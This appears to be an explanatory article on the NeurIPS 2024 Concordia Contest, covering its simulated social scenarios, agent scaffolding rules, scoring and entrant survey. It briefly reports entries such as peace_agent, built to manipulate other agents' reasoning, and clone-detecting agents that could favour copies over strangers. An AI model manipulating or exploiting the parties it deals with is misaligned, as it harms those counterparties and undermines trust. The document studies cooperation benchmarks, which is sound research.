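# The NeurIPS 2024 Concordia Contest: its scenarios, agent rules and scoring

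## What the contest was and why it tested cooperation with strangers

The Concordia Contest was a competition at NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest yearly conferences on machine learning. Entrants wrote agents, programs that use a language model to decide what a character says and does. The organisers placed those agents in simulated social situations with other agents and measured how well they cooperated. The simulations took place entirely in written English. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, organised the contest with colleagues from Google DeepMind, MIT, UC Berkeley and University College London.

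The Cooperative AI Foundation counted 197 individual participants, 878 submission attempts and 25 teams that submitted a final agent (*Concordia Contest*, 2025). Teams could submit repeatedly for feedback before the deadline, which probably explains most of the gap between the number of attempts and the number of final teams. All entries ran on the same language model and faced versions of five basic situations, and the organisers ranked them in two stages. The foundation aimed first to build a community of researchers working on cooperation among language models, and second to find out which agent designs cooperate better. Organisers and contestants together wrote the fullest account of the contest, *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), so it is not an independent account.

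### Mixed motives

The contest used mixed-motive situations, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gives an everyday example. A driver is blocking the lane while waiting for another car to leave a parking space. The driver would make room for the cars behind to pass, but one of them might take the space when it opens. Everyone would benefit if the drivers behind could credibly promise to keep going, but they have no easy way to do so.

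Chess players can't make a deal that benefits both, because one player's gain is the other's loss. Two people carrying a sofa may misunderstand each other, but neither has a reason to cheat. Trust, deception and commitment become problems when people's interests overlap only partly, and Dafoe and colleagues therefore argue that research on pure common interest needs to be complemented by research on these mixed situations. The contest's organisers had such situations in mind. Their NeurIPS abstract, *The Concordia Contest*, lists the skills they hoped to test, including promise-keeping, reciprocity, partner choice and sanctioning, which means penalising bad behaviour.

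### One turn in Concordia

The contest ran on Concordia, Google DeepMind's open-source library for simulations in which language-model agents act through text. Concordia borrows the format of tabletop role-playing games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where players say what their characters attempt and a Game Master tells them what happens. In Concordia, the Game Master is a program built around a language model, and it handles every part of the simulated world that the agents do not control, as Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) explain in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*.

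Suppose a character named Alice has three coins and is at a market where Bob sells apples. Her turn begins when her agent receives an observation in a sentence or two of English, such as "Bob has apples on his stall and wants two coins for each." The agent stores this in its memory and builds a prompt from its information about Alice and her circumstances. The language model responds with an action, also written as a sentence rather than chosen from a fixed list, such as "Alice offers Bob four coins for two apples."

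The Game Master now rules on the attempt. It keeps exact track of quantities the experimenter has chosen, such as money, possessions or votes. Alice has only three coins, so the Game Master can reject the offer and tell her agent that the action was invalid. If she offers three coins instead, the Game Master writes an event statement recording the offer, adds it to its own memory and works out who noticed. Bob's agent receives an observation describing the offer, while a trader out of earshot receives nothing. Bob's agent then states an action, and if he accepts, the Game Master moves the coins and the apples. The Game Master also settles clashes, such as when two buyers reach for the last apple at once.

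Vezhnevets and colleagues write the ruling as

*e* ~ *p*( · | *f*(*z*), *a* )

where *a* is the attempted action, *f*(*z*) is a text describing the current state of the world, *p* is the language model and *e* is the resulting event. The tilde means that the event is a draw from a probability distribution, so the same action in the same state may turn out differently on another run. Ordinary program code can do part of the work, such as the arithmetic on Alice's coins.

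The contest used version 1.8.9 of the Concordia library, and the current version is arranged differently. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0* describes a later redesign that simplified memory handling and made the simulation's clock optional.

### Substrate, players and scenario

The organisers' test relies on Alice's agent and the market being separate pieces of software, so that an experimenter can replace one and keep the other. They call the rules and setting of a social situation, without its players, the *substrate*. Here it is the market, its goods and the way a sale works. The *focal agent* is the submitted agent under test. The other players form the *background population*, and the entrant did not write their strategies. A *scenario* combines a substrate with a background population and a mode, which determines whether copies of the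 focal agent make up most of the players or the focal agent is in the minority. For example, the same market makes one scenario with obliging traders and another with stubborn ones.

Smith and colleagues write a scenario as *G* = ⟨*E*, *ρ*, *m*⟩, where *E* is the substrate, *ρ* is the background players' strategy and *m* is the mode. The substrate consists of the possible states of the world, what each player can observe and do, and the probabilities of what follows from the players' joint actions. It contains no payoffs, and the organisers score the focal agent's strategy in the scenario as a whole.

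The split between substrate and background population comes from Melting Pot, a test suite for agents that learn by trial and error in simple game worlds. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) wrote it as an equation in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*: "Substrate + Background Population = Scenario". They reasoned that because one agent's behaviour is part of another agent's environment, changing an agent's partners creates a new test without building a new game.

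### The case for unfamiliar partners

In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, researchers judge the program only on examples they kept back, because it may simply have memorised the labels of those it has already seen. Tests of social skill have the same problem when the partners are familiar. An entrant who can practise against the same stallholder every day may discover that he always drops his price at the third refusal, and may write an agent that refuses three times. That agent will do well at this stall, but its success will be no evidence that it can bargain. Leibo and colleagues point out more generally that a strategy that works against a fixed set of co-players can become useless once the co-players change.

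Smith and colleagues criticise existing tests for mostly either keeping the partners fixed or setting the players fully against each other. To address this, they used held-out scenarios, which the organisers kept secret until entrants had submitted their final agents. Agents faced these scenarios zero-shot, meaning without prior practice on the scenario or with the partners in it. The Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM) at MIT, in *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024* (2024), described the task as cooperating in groups "that also contain strangers".

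The organisers also had a practical motive. They expected people to use personal language-model agents more and more, and they argued in the NeurIPS abstract that these agents' ability to cooperate with many kinds of actor, human or machine, would soon be very important. An assistant that negotiates for its owner will have to deal with counterparties its developer never tested it with.

The organisers derived the practice and test scenarios from the same five substrates. They varied the time, the place and the number of players, and for the test they added background players that entrants had not encountered. Entrants therefore knew in advance that some scenarios would involve haggling, for example, but not where or with whom. This fits the comparison with supervised learning, where test photographs usually show the same kinds of object as the training photographs. It also means that the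 phrase "novel social situations", which Smith and colleagues use, should be read narrowly, as new instances of familiar kinds of situation with new players in them.

A second leak is harder to stop, because the text that language models learn from includes the research literature on cooperation. Vezhnevets and colleagues consider it invalid to test a language model by asking it to play the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it has already learned from many papers on the game. In this standard game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Vezhnevets and colleagues list the problem as unsolved, though many researchers think a new story with the same incentives avoids it. Hiding the scenarios from entrants doesn't remove the model's knowledge of game theory. Since every entry used the same model, that knowledge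 was available to all of them, and it probably distorts comparisons between entries less than it distorts claims about how cooperative such agents are in absolute terms.

### What counts as cooperative intelligence

Smith and colleagues start from a definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) treat intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Legg and Hutter write in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that dealing with one fixed and known environment is not enough, and that an intelligent agent can handle a range of possibilities that nobody could wholly anticipate. Smith and colleagues extend the definition to include a wide range of co-players as well as environments.

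Strictly speaking, adding the other players is redundant, because they are already part of each agent's environment, but it helps to diagnose failures. An agent that bargains badly with every partner probably doesn't understand bargaining well, but if it bargains badly only with stubborn partners, the problem comes from the type of partner rather than the market.

But an agent could also succeed with many partners in many settings by cheating them, so the definition has to require cooperation, which the organisers did in two ways. The Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement, *Concordia Contest 2024*, defined a cooperatively intelligent agent as one that can reach its own goals in ways that also raise social welfare, across many settings and with many kinds of partner. The 2025 paper focuses on goals that represent mutual gains.

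Mutual gain does not always raise social welfare. Two traders who agree to keep their prices high both gain, but their customers may lose more than the traders make. A trader may also raise social welfare without mutual gain if he gives his stock to people who need it more and leaves himself worse off. Price-fixing is the more worrying case, and it is plausible, since Dafoe and colleagues warn that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude outsiders.

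The later definition is easier to apply. A measure of social welfare has to weigh one person's benefit against another's, and philosophers and economists have disputed for decades whether and how anyone can do that. Smith and colleagues say they wanted to avoid this dispute, so they designed situations in which they already knew which strategies were cooperative and scored each agent by its part in cooperative play. The drawback is that every result depends partly on the designers' own view of what cooperation looks like.

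They also confined the protocol to *cooperation-eliciting* scenarios, in which a focal agent does well if, and only if, it finds and takes opportunities for mutual gain. An agent cannot do well by swindling others in such a scenario, so its own success can be used to measure its cooperativeness. This inference holds only to the extent that the scenarios fit the definition. Smith and colleagues describe the contest in practice more cautiously. They say that agents did have short-term incentives to defect, and that defecting "typically" lowered both social welfare and the defector's own return, which leaves room for exceptions that the definition excludes.

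### Two veils of ignorance

Smith and colleagues call the entrants' position a "veil of ignorance". The phrase comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. Smith and colleagues apply it to two kinds of ignorance.

Entrants had to finish their agents without knowing the scenarios or the other players' strategies. They did know how the organisers would measure cooperation and that the scenarios would generally reward it. This knowledge was of limited help, because cooperation takes a different form in each setting. For a driver waiting at a parking space it means letting others through, and for a trader it may mean settling for a modest profit. The agent has to work out during play what cooperation involves and whether its partners are willing, a process Smith and colleagues describe as gradually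 removing the veil through interaction.

Entrants also wrote their code without knowing the life histories of the characters their agents would play. The organisers gave each character its own memories, personality traits and social station. Smith and colleagues say that the history remains hidden from "the decision process", which is an odd phrase, since Concordia agents draw on their memories whenever they act. The phrase is clearer in light of their reason for the rule, which is that they wanted a design that would work for many different sorts of people. An entrant who knew that the agent would always play a wealthy and trusting merchant could have written code for that merchant alone.

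This second veil is closer to Rawls's, because it hides a position in society. But Rawls used the device to arrive at fair principles, whereas the organisers used it to get general-purpose code, and not knowing a character's biography doesn't oblige an entrant to be fair. The scenarios in which copies of one agent form the majority do put some pressure on entrants to be fair, because the same code fills several roles at once, and an agent written to exploit others will often be interacting with a copy of itself.

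## What entrants had to build

Entrants wrote the code around a language model that the organisers supplied. Smith and colleagues call this code *scaffolding*. It prepares the model's input, keeps the agent's memory and structures the agent's decisions. In the market example, when Bob's offer reaches Alice's agent, the scaffolding determines what the model reads before writing Alice's reply.

Smith and colleagues write the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, as

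*π* ≡ LLM( *f*(*o*) )

Here *o* is the observation from the Game Master, *f* is the scaffolding that turns it into a prompt, and LLM is the organisers' model, which turns the prompt into a probability distribution over possible replies. Teams could change only *f*.

The formula shows a single model call, but the organisers allowed several. An agent that has the model summarise the situation in one call and choose an action in a second would be LLM(*f*₂(LLM(*f*₁(*o*)))). The formula also includes only one observation, but agents had memories, so in practice *f* used what the agent had stored as well as the latest text.

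Scaffolding let entrants use ordinary program code for some tasks that it handles more reliably than a small language model. The code could keep a lasting memory, do arithmetic, enforce logical constraints and condense long observations. For example, Alice's agent could calculate the price per apple or discard an offer she can't afford before it reaches the Game Master. One entrant's code repository, *concordia contest neurips 2024*, lists a summary of the past 24 hours of observations, a search for the ten most relevant memories and a system for tracking how trustworthy the other players are.

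Each team had to use the same agent in every scenario, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's announcement. That agent had to haggle over fruit, choose a pub with friends and negotiate an alliance between villages. It also had to be able to play any character, because the organisers hid the characters' life histories from entrants.

### One decision in two agents

The organisers gave entrants a starter notebook, a web page where they could edit and run an agent with little or no programming. Its agent used three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do here? The introduction to Concordia's code, *A library for generative social simulation*, credits them to the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who argued that people generally act as though answering these questions.

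In Concordia, each question is a separate component of the agent. An agent can have many "context" components, which contribute information, but only one "acting" component, which combines that information and returns a single action (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine*, 2025). That paper describes a later version of the library, but the developers had introduced this agent structure by September 2024, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025).

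Suppose Bob has refused three coins for two apples and repeats his price of two coins each. Alice's agent stores this observation, retrieves related memories, and calls the model four times to produce her next action. The scaffolding first prompts the model to describe the situation, and the model may answer that Alice is bargaining with a seller who won't lower his price. The scaffolding then supplies memories from Alice's life and prompts the model to describe what kind of person she is. If a merchant once cheated her, the model may answer that she is proud and suspicious of traders. The third prompt includes both answers and has the model predict what such a person does in such a situation, and the model may answer that she buys elsewhere. Finally, the acting component combines the three answers and prompts the model for an action, and the model writes "Alice thanks Bob and walks to the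 next stall."

The code isn't specific to apples or to Alice. The same questions produce different answers when the character has different memories, so the design handles hidden life histories well. But none of the questions is about what Alice stands to gain. The agent never compared leaving with buying one apple for two coins, which might have suited both her and Bob.

Hyeonggeun Yun's entry, which he named hgyun_loss_aversion_agent_v3_plus2, concentrated on consequences instead. Loss aversion is a term from behavioural economics for people's tendency to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. Yun's agent gave each option a loss score from 0 to 10 and chose the option with the lowest expected loss. In symbols, it chose

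*a*\* = arg min E[ *ℓ*(*a*) ], with 0 ≤ *ℓ*(*a*) ≤ 10

where *ℓ*(*a*) is the loss from option *a*, and E is the average over possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. In Alice's position the agent might give an expected loss of 8 to leaving without fruit, 5 to repeating an offer Bob has already refused, and 3 to buying one apple. It would then buy the apple, whatever kind of person Alice is, unless her character had affected the scores.

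Yun also says that the agent takes risks when it faces losses and avoids them when it faces gains. The rule above does not produce that behaviour by itself. A certain loss of 5 has the same expected loss as an even chance of losing 0 or 10, so the rule ranks them equally. Any preference about risk has to come from how the agent assigns its scores. If the language model supplies those scores, the calculation is only as accurate as the model's guesses.

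Other teams used the same freedom in very different ways. The entrants' own descriptions, which Smith and colleagues reproduce, include these designs:

| Entry | How the agent reached a decision |
|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | Looked for common ground between the other players while keeping its own expected profit in view |
| MegaMind | Chose among several "expert" personalities according to what had happened so far |
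| code_agent | Scored actions with a utility function written in Python and added verbal reasoning about agreements and relationships |
| fluffyagent_v16 | Built a model of the world and the other players, then reasoned about it with a prompt based on game theory |
| Soft Negotiator | Limited its own worst-case loss while trying to increase other players' gains |
| peace_agent | Repeated other agents' statements in altered form to manipulate their reasoning |

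The peace_agent team described the contest as zero-sum, like chess, although the organisers had told entrants it was not. Neither the scoring formula nor the published rules prevented a team from building a manipulative agent, so the organisers relied on their scenarios to keep manipulation from raising scores.

### Rules and limits

Entrants could design and train their agents however they liked, but during evaluation the agents could not use plug-ins, databases or other software services unless the organisers had provided or permitted them. Without this rule, an entrant's scaffolding could have passed each decision to a stronger model elsewhere.

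The organisers also capped the number of model calls an agent could make per step and the length of the model's inputs and outputs. They wanted all agents to compete in the same "weight category" and needed to predict how long the evaluation would take and what it would cost. Smith and colleagues give no figures for these caps. According to Ecosyste.ms, Concordia's developers added a tool on 20 September 2024, early in the contest, that swaps the model for an inactive stand-in after a set number of calls. The organisers probably used it to enforce the cap on calls.

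Careful deliberation quickly used up the calls allowed under the cap. The three-question agent in the example needs four calls for one action, and an agent that asked the model to score six options separately would need six calls before acting. An entrant who wanted to add a question about, say, Bob's intentions might have had to remove another question or combine two in one prompt.

The development phase ran from 15 September to 15 November 2024, and final submissions were due four days later. During development, each team could submit an agent once every 24 hours, or about 60 times at most. Each submission received an automated score, which appeared on a public leaderboard but did not count towards the final ranking. Teams still watched the leaderboard closely, and many tried to guess rivals' methods from the names of their agents. A few disguised their own agents' names to make this harder.

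Every team in the evaluation phase had to share its source code privately with the organisers for checking. Teams could appear on the leaderboard without publishing their code, but the organisers could withhold prizes from those that didn't publish it. Each person could belong to only one team, and the organisers could disqualify entries that overlapped heavily. These rules stopped entrants from improving their odds by submitting versions of one agent under different names.

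### Why every entry used Gemma 2 9B

The official model was Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with nine billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The organisers used the instruction-tuned version, which has extra training in following requests. Smith and colleagues say that it performed best for its cost when they compared it with other models of the time, including Llama and Mistral models, but they don't give the figures. Cost mattered because a simulation needs many model calls, and the organisers had to run every final agent as well as several baseline agents of their own.

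Requiring a single model also made the contest fairer, since a wealthy team could not buy access to a stronger one. And it removed a *confounder*, a second difference between entries that could explain a result. If Alice's agent ran on a large model and Bob's on a small one, and Alice got better deals, nobody could tell whether her agent had better scaffolding or just a better model.

This is a good reason to use one model, but the comparison of scaffolding still depends on that model. A long series of questions may help a small model that easily loses track but add little to a large one, while a detailed prompt about game theory may confuse the small model and help the large one. The contest therefore compared scaffolding only for Gemma 2 9B, and the order of the entries could change on another model. Smith and colleagues say they did not have enough computing power to check this by repeating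 the evaluation with other models.

### The price of a small model

Entrants named the language model's behaviour and reasoning as their hardest problem. They often found that an agent said one thing in conversation and then did another. Alice might agree to pay two coins, for example, and then offer only one. An agent running on Gemma 2 9B may break a promise like this only because the model has lost track of the conversation. Promise-keeping was one of the skills the organisers hoped to test, but a low score does not show whether an agent was dishonest or incoherent.

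Smith and colleagues also found that some agents did not follow their intended strategies. They had a language model summarise each agent's strategy from its code and compare the summary with logs of what the agent did. The model may have made mistakes, but its findings fit what entrants saw in their logs.

The model's output was sometimes unusable. Smith and colleagues list this among the limitations of their results and say it restricted what they could learn about cooperation. Concordia's developers had tried to reduce such failures, and their release of 17 September 2024 included fixes for Gemma 2 replies that broke off mid-sentence.

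These failures make poor results hard to interpret. If an agent fails to persuade anyone, its scaffolding may be badly designed, or the model may be too weak to carry out a good design. The contest tested every design on the same small model from 2024, so its results can't be used to tell which explanation is right. They are also weak evidence of how the same scaffolding would perform with a more capable model.

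### What entrants reported

Twenty of the 25 final teams answered a survey after the contest. Fourteen said they didn't have enough computing power, which limited their testing, their experiments with different models and their attempts to build their own leaderboards. The other six said they had enough. The survey probably understates the problem, because it left out anyone who gave up for lack of resources before submitting a final agent.

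The shortage also weakens the claim that teams competed on equal terms. All agents had the same model and the same caps in the final evaluation, but a team with more computing power could run many more private tests beforehand. The organisers tried to narrow this gap by offering $50,000 in computing credits to people from under-resourced and underrepresented groups. The Cooperative AI Foundation later reported that contestants had received $33,000 in computing support.

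Entrants struggled to reproduce the official evaluation on their own machines, and they complained of incomplete logs and errors in the tutorials. They also reported that the evaluation model changed mid-contest, which made earlier scores a poor guide to later ones. Smith and colleagues do not say which model the organisers used before the change or when they made it.

The library also changed while entrants were working. On 8 October its developers altered how a common component retrieves memories and warned that many agents might behave differently. The release of 19 October, about a month after development had begun, added the substrate in which villages negotiate an alliance. On 13 November, two days before development ended, the developers fixed a bug that had kept some players from seeing the outcomes of certain steps. These changes made it hard for entrants to tell whether a change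 in score came from their agent or from the test.

Smith and colleagues also compared teams' ratings of their own skills with their final ranks. Teams that claimed more experience with open-source code placed much better, with a correlation of −0.95 (negative because a better rank is a lower number). The correlation was −0.81 for general programming skill but only −0.10 for machine learning. Teams that rated themselves highly on game theory or on working with language models tended to place slightly or moderately worse. This suggests that the contest rewarded skill at working with an unfamiliar, changing library, perhaps more than ideas about cooperation. But the correlations come from self-ratings by at most 20 teams, and −0.95 is surprisingly strong for such data.

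### Rebuilding the agents

Smith and colleagues released the agents' code, so other researchers could run the same scaffolding on a stronger model and see which failures disappear. This is simplest with the version of Concordia used in the contest, 1.8.9. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025), ready-made sets of components called "prefabs" replaced the "factories" that assembled agents when Concordia was redesigned for version 2.0, which also added an "engine" to organise the exchanges between agents and the Game Master. The developers at first kept some of the outdated code but deleted all of it in February 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026). Running a contest agent on the current version will therefore probably require rewriting part of the agent's code.

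## The five scenario families and the other players

An entrant's scaffolding had to work in five substrates: Haggling, Pub Coordination, Labor Collective Action, Reality Show and State Formation. In their NeurIPS abstract, the organisers promised situations in which cooperation is valuable but hard to achieve, and each substrate gives the players something to gain by working together and a reason not to. Smith and colleagues describe the payoffs in words, without numerical rules, so all payoff figures in the examples below are illustrative. In the contest, a scoring program built on a language model turned each outcome into a number, using different criteria for each substrate.

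### Haggling

Two to four merchants in a town called Fruitville bargain over the price of fruit. They have several rounds to talk and make offers, and they may leave without making a sale.

Suppose a box of apples cost the seller 2 coins, and the buyer can resell it at home for 5. If they agree on a price *p*, then

seller's gain = *p* − 2

buyer's gain = 5 − *p*

The two gains add up to 3 coins at any price, and without a sale both are zero. Any price between 2 and 5 leaves both merchants better off, but each is tempted to hold out for a larger share of the 3 coins and risk losing the sale.

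Suppose the seller thinks the buyer has a 40% chance of accepting 4.5 coins and a 90% chance of accepting 3.5. Asking for 4.5 earns the seller 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 coin on average, while asking for 3.5 earns 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. The buyer's average gain rises from 0.2 to 1.35. The lower price is better for both, but only because this buyer is likely to refuse the higher one. If the buyer accepted anything below 5, the seller would earn more by asking for 4.5.

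Bargaining in the contest was messier. The entry shuqing_bossy played Maeve Parsnipvale, who was trying to sell bruised apples to a merchant named Linnea. Maeve said she had paid two coins apiece for them and offered them at one and a half. She called one coin too low, then proposed one and a quarter. A language model's summary of the exchange, produced for Smith and colleagues, praised the "pragmatic agreement" that followed. If Maeve really had paid two coins, she was offering to lose three-quarters of a coin on every apple. That could be sensible if nobody else would buy bruised fruit, but the agent may have lost track of what it had paid.

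In another log, Ivy Mossheart offered "three coins and seven pence" for fruit she wanted to resell in her own town. The summary describes her as respectful and cooperative, but she never got a deal.

### Pub Coordination

A group of friends choose which pub to go to. They have favourites but also want to end up together. In social scenes, they can negotiate, persuade one another and share what they know.

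Suppose each friend gets 2 points for having company and 1 for being in a favourite pub. A player then gets 1 for sitting alone in a favourite pub, 2 for joining the others at a less-liked one, and 3 if the others give way and come to the favourite. Smith and colleagues say there is no explicit conflict, and no player gains when a friend has a bad evening, but two friends who each wait for the other to give way may both end up alone.

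Pubs may also close unexpectedly. A player who knows about a closure can save the group a wasted trip by mentioning it. Players can say whatever they like, so one could falsely claim that a rival pub has closed.

### Labor Collective Action

The characters are workers, a labor organizer and a boss who cuts wages. Over several days, the workers decide whether to strike or keep working. If enough of them strike, the boss comes under pressure to raise everyone's wages, including those of workers who stayed on the job.

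Suppose there are four workers, the boss has cut the daily wage from 4 coins to 2, and five days remain. Strikers earn nothing on the first day. If at least three workers strike that day, the boss restores the old wage for the other four days, and otherwise the wage stays at 2. One worker's total earnings are then:

| Other workers on strike | This worker strikes | This worker works |
|---|---|---|
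| None or one | 8 | 10 |
| Two | 16 | 10 |
| Three | 16 | 18 |

All four earn 16 if everyone strikes and 10 if nobody does, so the group should strike. But a single worker gains by striking only when exactly two others do, because only then does the result depend on her. In that case she gains 6 coins, and in every other case she loses 2. If *q* is the probability that exactly two others will strike, striking pays on average when

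6*q* > 2(1 − *q*), or *q* > 1/4

She therefore has a reason to work if she expects the strike to fail, and also if she expects it to succeed without her.

Repeating the choice over several days can weaken this temptation, because workers see what their colleagues do. Suppose the boss gives in only after two days with at least three strikers. A worker who strikes on both days earns 12 coins in total if the strike succeeds. One who works on both days while the other three strike earns 16. But if even one colleague follows her example and works on the second day, the strike fails and she earns 10.

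### Reality Show

Contestants on a television show play a series of small games. The three games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt. Contestants have time to discuss strategy before they commit to each action.

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and cooperating means swerving. Each would prefer the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash. In Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Cooperating means going after the stag. For two players, the payoffs to one of them might be:

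| Game | Both cooperate | Only the other player cooperates | Only this player cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Stag Hunt | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Talking helps most in Stag Hunt. A hunter who believes the other's promise to go after the stag does best by going too, so both have a reason to keep their word. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who believes the other's promise to cooperate can earn 5 by betraying them instead of 3 by cooperating. In Chicken, each driver wants to seem certain not to swerve, so talk may make a crash more likely.

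An agent also needs to know which game it is in. If it expects the other player not to cooperate, its best reply is to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma but to swerve in Chicken. Reputation carries over between games, so a contestant who broke a promise earlier may find nobody willing to risk the stag hunt. Of the five substrates, this one is probably the most affected by what a language model has already read, since all three games are textbook examples.

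### State Formation

Raiders threaten two villages, and the elders, who are the main characters, try to negotiate an alliance. Each elder also has to satisfy influential villagers, who are supporting characters and may want different things from the deal.

The alliance involves a public good, which benefits people whether or not they contributed to it. If one village sends guards who keep the raiders out of the area, the other village is safer too. This creates a temptation to promise a fair share of the defence and then leave the work to the neighbours. Smith and colleagues therefore intended the substrate to test whether agents keep their agreements as well as whether they reach them.

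In one log, an elder named Ella steered the talks away from cultural exchange and towards joint patrols. She also asked Victoria, apparently one of her own villagers, to support the alliance with Logan. According to the summary, others were dismissive of Ella, but she stayed composed. An elder can fail by neglecting either the talks or the villagers, because a treaty is of little use if the villagers won't supply the guards.

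### The eight skill tags

Before the competition began, the organisers labelled each substrate with the skills they thought it would demand. Doing this in advance meant that the agents' results could not influence the labels. They used eight tags:

| Tag | What the agent has to do | Substrates |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Get the best outcome it can for itself by communicating | Haggling, State Formation |
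| Persuasion | Convince others with reasons while remaining cooperative | All except Haggling |
| Discouraging antisocial behavior | Recognise uncooperative acts and penalise them suitably | Labor Collective Action, Reality Show |
| Calculation | Reason about payoffs in numbers | Haggling, Labor Collective Action, Reality Show |
| Coordination | Match its choices to other players' for mutual benefit | Pub Coordination |
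| Hidden information | Decide without knowing everything other players know | Pub Coordination |
| Social networks | Deal with relationships that affect who influences whom | Pub Coordination |
| Convention following | Adopt shared norms that emerge during play | Reality Show |

The labels are the designers' judgement, and some are debatable. Haggling lacks the persuasion tag, even though Maeve told Linnea that the bruised apples would make a delicious pie. Calculation is as useful for cheating others as for cooperating with them. Three tags apply only to Pub Coordination, so an agent's poor performance there could reflect weakness in any of the three skills.

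### How the organisers made cooperation pay

To build scenarios that elicit cooperation, the organisers first had to decide which behaviour counted as cooperative. They drew on the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1973 simplified problems involving many people by giving each person two options, such as wearing a helmet in ice hockey or not. The payoff from either option depends on how many others choose it, as in the strike table. Smith and colleagues sorted the players' combined strategies into a cooperative set and a non-cooperative set, and made sure the substrates allowed a variety of both.

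A decision to strike or work fits this scheme well, but a price does not. The buyer is better off whether the apples sell for 3.5 coins or 4.9, though many people would call only the first price fair. Smith and colleagues give no rule for when bargaining stops being cooperative.

They then wrote background players based on common patterns of human behaviour. These included naive altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators. In the strike scenario, for instance, a naive altruist might strike whatever the others do, a stubborn worker might refuse to join however good the arguments, and a conditional cooperator would strike as long as enough others did.

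The background players can determine whether a player earns more by cooperating. If three naive altruists are on strike in the one-day example, the fourth worker earns 18 coins by working and 16 by joining them. Three conditional cooperators would be harder to exploit. In the two-day version, they could return to work after seeing her do so, which would leave her with 10 coins instead of the 12 she could have earned by striking. Background players also matter in the market. If a generous buyer pays 6 coins for apples worth 5 to her, the seller gains 4 coins and she loses 1, so the seller does well even though the trade doesn't benefit them both.

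Smith and colleagues say they designed the background strategies so that each scenario as a whole would reward cooperation. But they write that the test scenarios contained multiple opportunities to exploit irrational behaviour. Where such exploitation raised an agent's return, a high return could reflect skill at taking advantage of weak players.

### Residents and visitors

The organisers ran scenarios in two modes, which differ in how many players use the submitted agent. In resident mode, three of the four workers in the earlier example are copies of the focal agent and one is a stranger. If the stranger always works, the three copies can still win the one-day strike and earn 16 each, while the stranger earns 18. If the copies work too, everyone earns 10. Resident mode therefore tests whether the copies keep cooperating despite a defector or, when the stranger is cooperative, whether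 their cooperation is stable.

In visitor mode, the proportions are reversed, and one copy of the focal agent joins three strangers. When the strangers are cooperative, this mode tests whether the agent can learn local conventions that differ from its own way of cooperating. For example, if the strangers strike only after an evening vote, an agent that walks out alone that morning is willing to cooperate but loses a day's pay for nothing. It has to notice the custom and wait for the vote.

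The idea comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies whether a common strategy can survive when a few individuals start behaving differently. In that theory, it matters how well the newcomers do. A free-rider who earns 18 beside strikers earning 16 would tend to have more imitators, and striking would die out. The contest scores an entry on how its focal agents do, so the three strikers could score well even though the stranger did better. Resident mode tests whether cooperation survives during a game, which is a weaker property than evolutionary stability.

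Resident mode also gave entrants a reason to write agents that recognise their own copies. The entry Sherlock looked for other copies of itself and changed its strategy depending on whether it found any. Secret AIgent also had a clone detector, meant to encourage cooperation among identical agents. Such an agent can treat its copies well and strangers badly, which reduces the pressure towards fairness that comes from playing several roles at once. Sherlock placed 23rd and Secret AIgent 20th in a first-stage ranking of 26 agents.

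The two modes are hard to apply to the smallest groups. In a market of two merchants, one focal agent paired with one stranger is in neither the majority nor the minority. Smith and colleagues do not explain how they handled this case.

### What was new in the test

The test used the same five scenario families as the development phase, but with different times, places, numbers of players and background players. Some of these changes alter the problem much more than others.

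Moving a strike to another town or decade does not change the workers' incentives. It can expose an agent whose code depends on particular names or details, but a sound strategy for the old strike should also work in the new one. Changing the number of players can change the incentives. A third merchant may give a buyer someone else to buy from, which weakens a seller who holds out for a high price. In a larger workforce, each worker has to re-estimate how likely her choice is to decide the outcome.

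New partners can change the best strategy even when everything else stays the same, as altruists and conditional cooperators do in the strike scenario. Melting Pot relied on new partners, including in its second version, which *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes. The Concordia test kept the new partners and also varied the settings.

The change of partners was also larger than entrants had reason to expect. During development, the organisers supplied only cooperation-oriented background players. For the test, they wrote new ones and added the agents from the five best submissions. They also made some populations deliberately uncooperative to see whether agents could adapt when there was little chance to cooperate. An agent that had learned during development to trust everyone could lose badly to these players. Smith and colleagues guarantee in one passage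 that the scenarios in both phases had cooperation-oriented populations, but they describe exceptions in a later one. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest* likewise presents scenarios in which agents must cooperate to obtain high returns.

None of this required an agent to handle an unfamiliar family of problems. An entrant could write five strategies, one for each substrate, add code to recognise which was needed, and still comply with the rule that each team use a single agent. The super_agent team described a fixed risk-averse strategy "adapted per scenario", which may have worked in a similar way. The synthetic_tom team had its agent infer the rules and payoffs from what had happened so far. That method could in principle carry over to a sixth substrate, but the contest had none on which to compare the two approaches.

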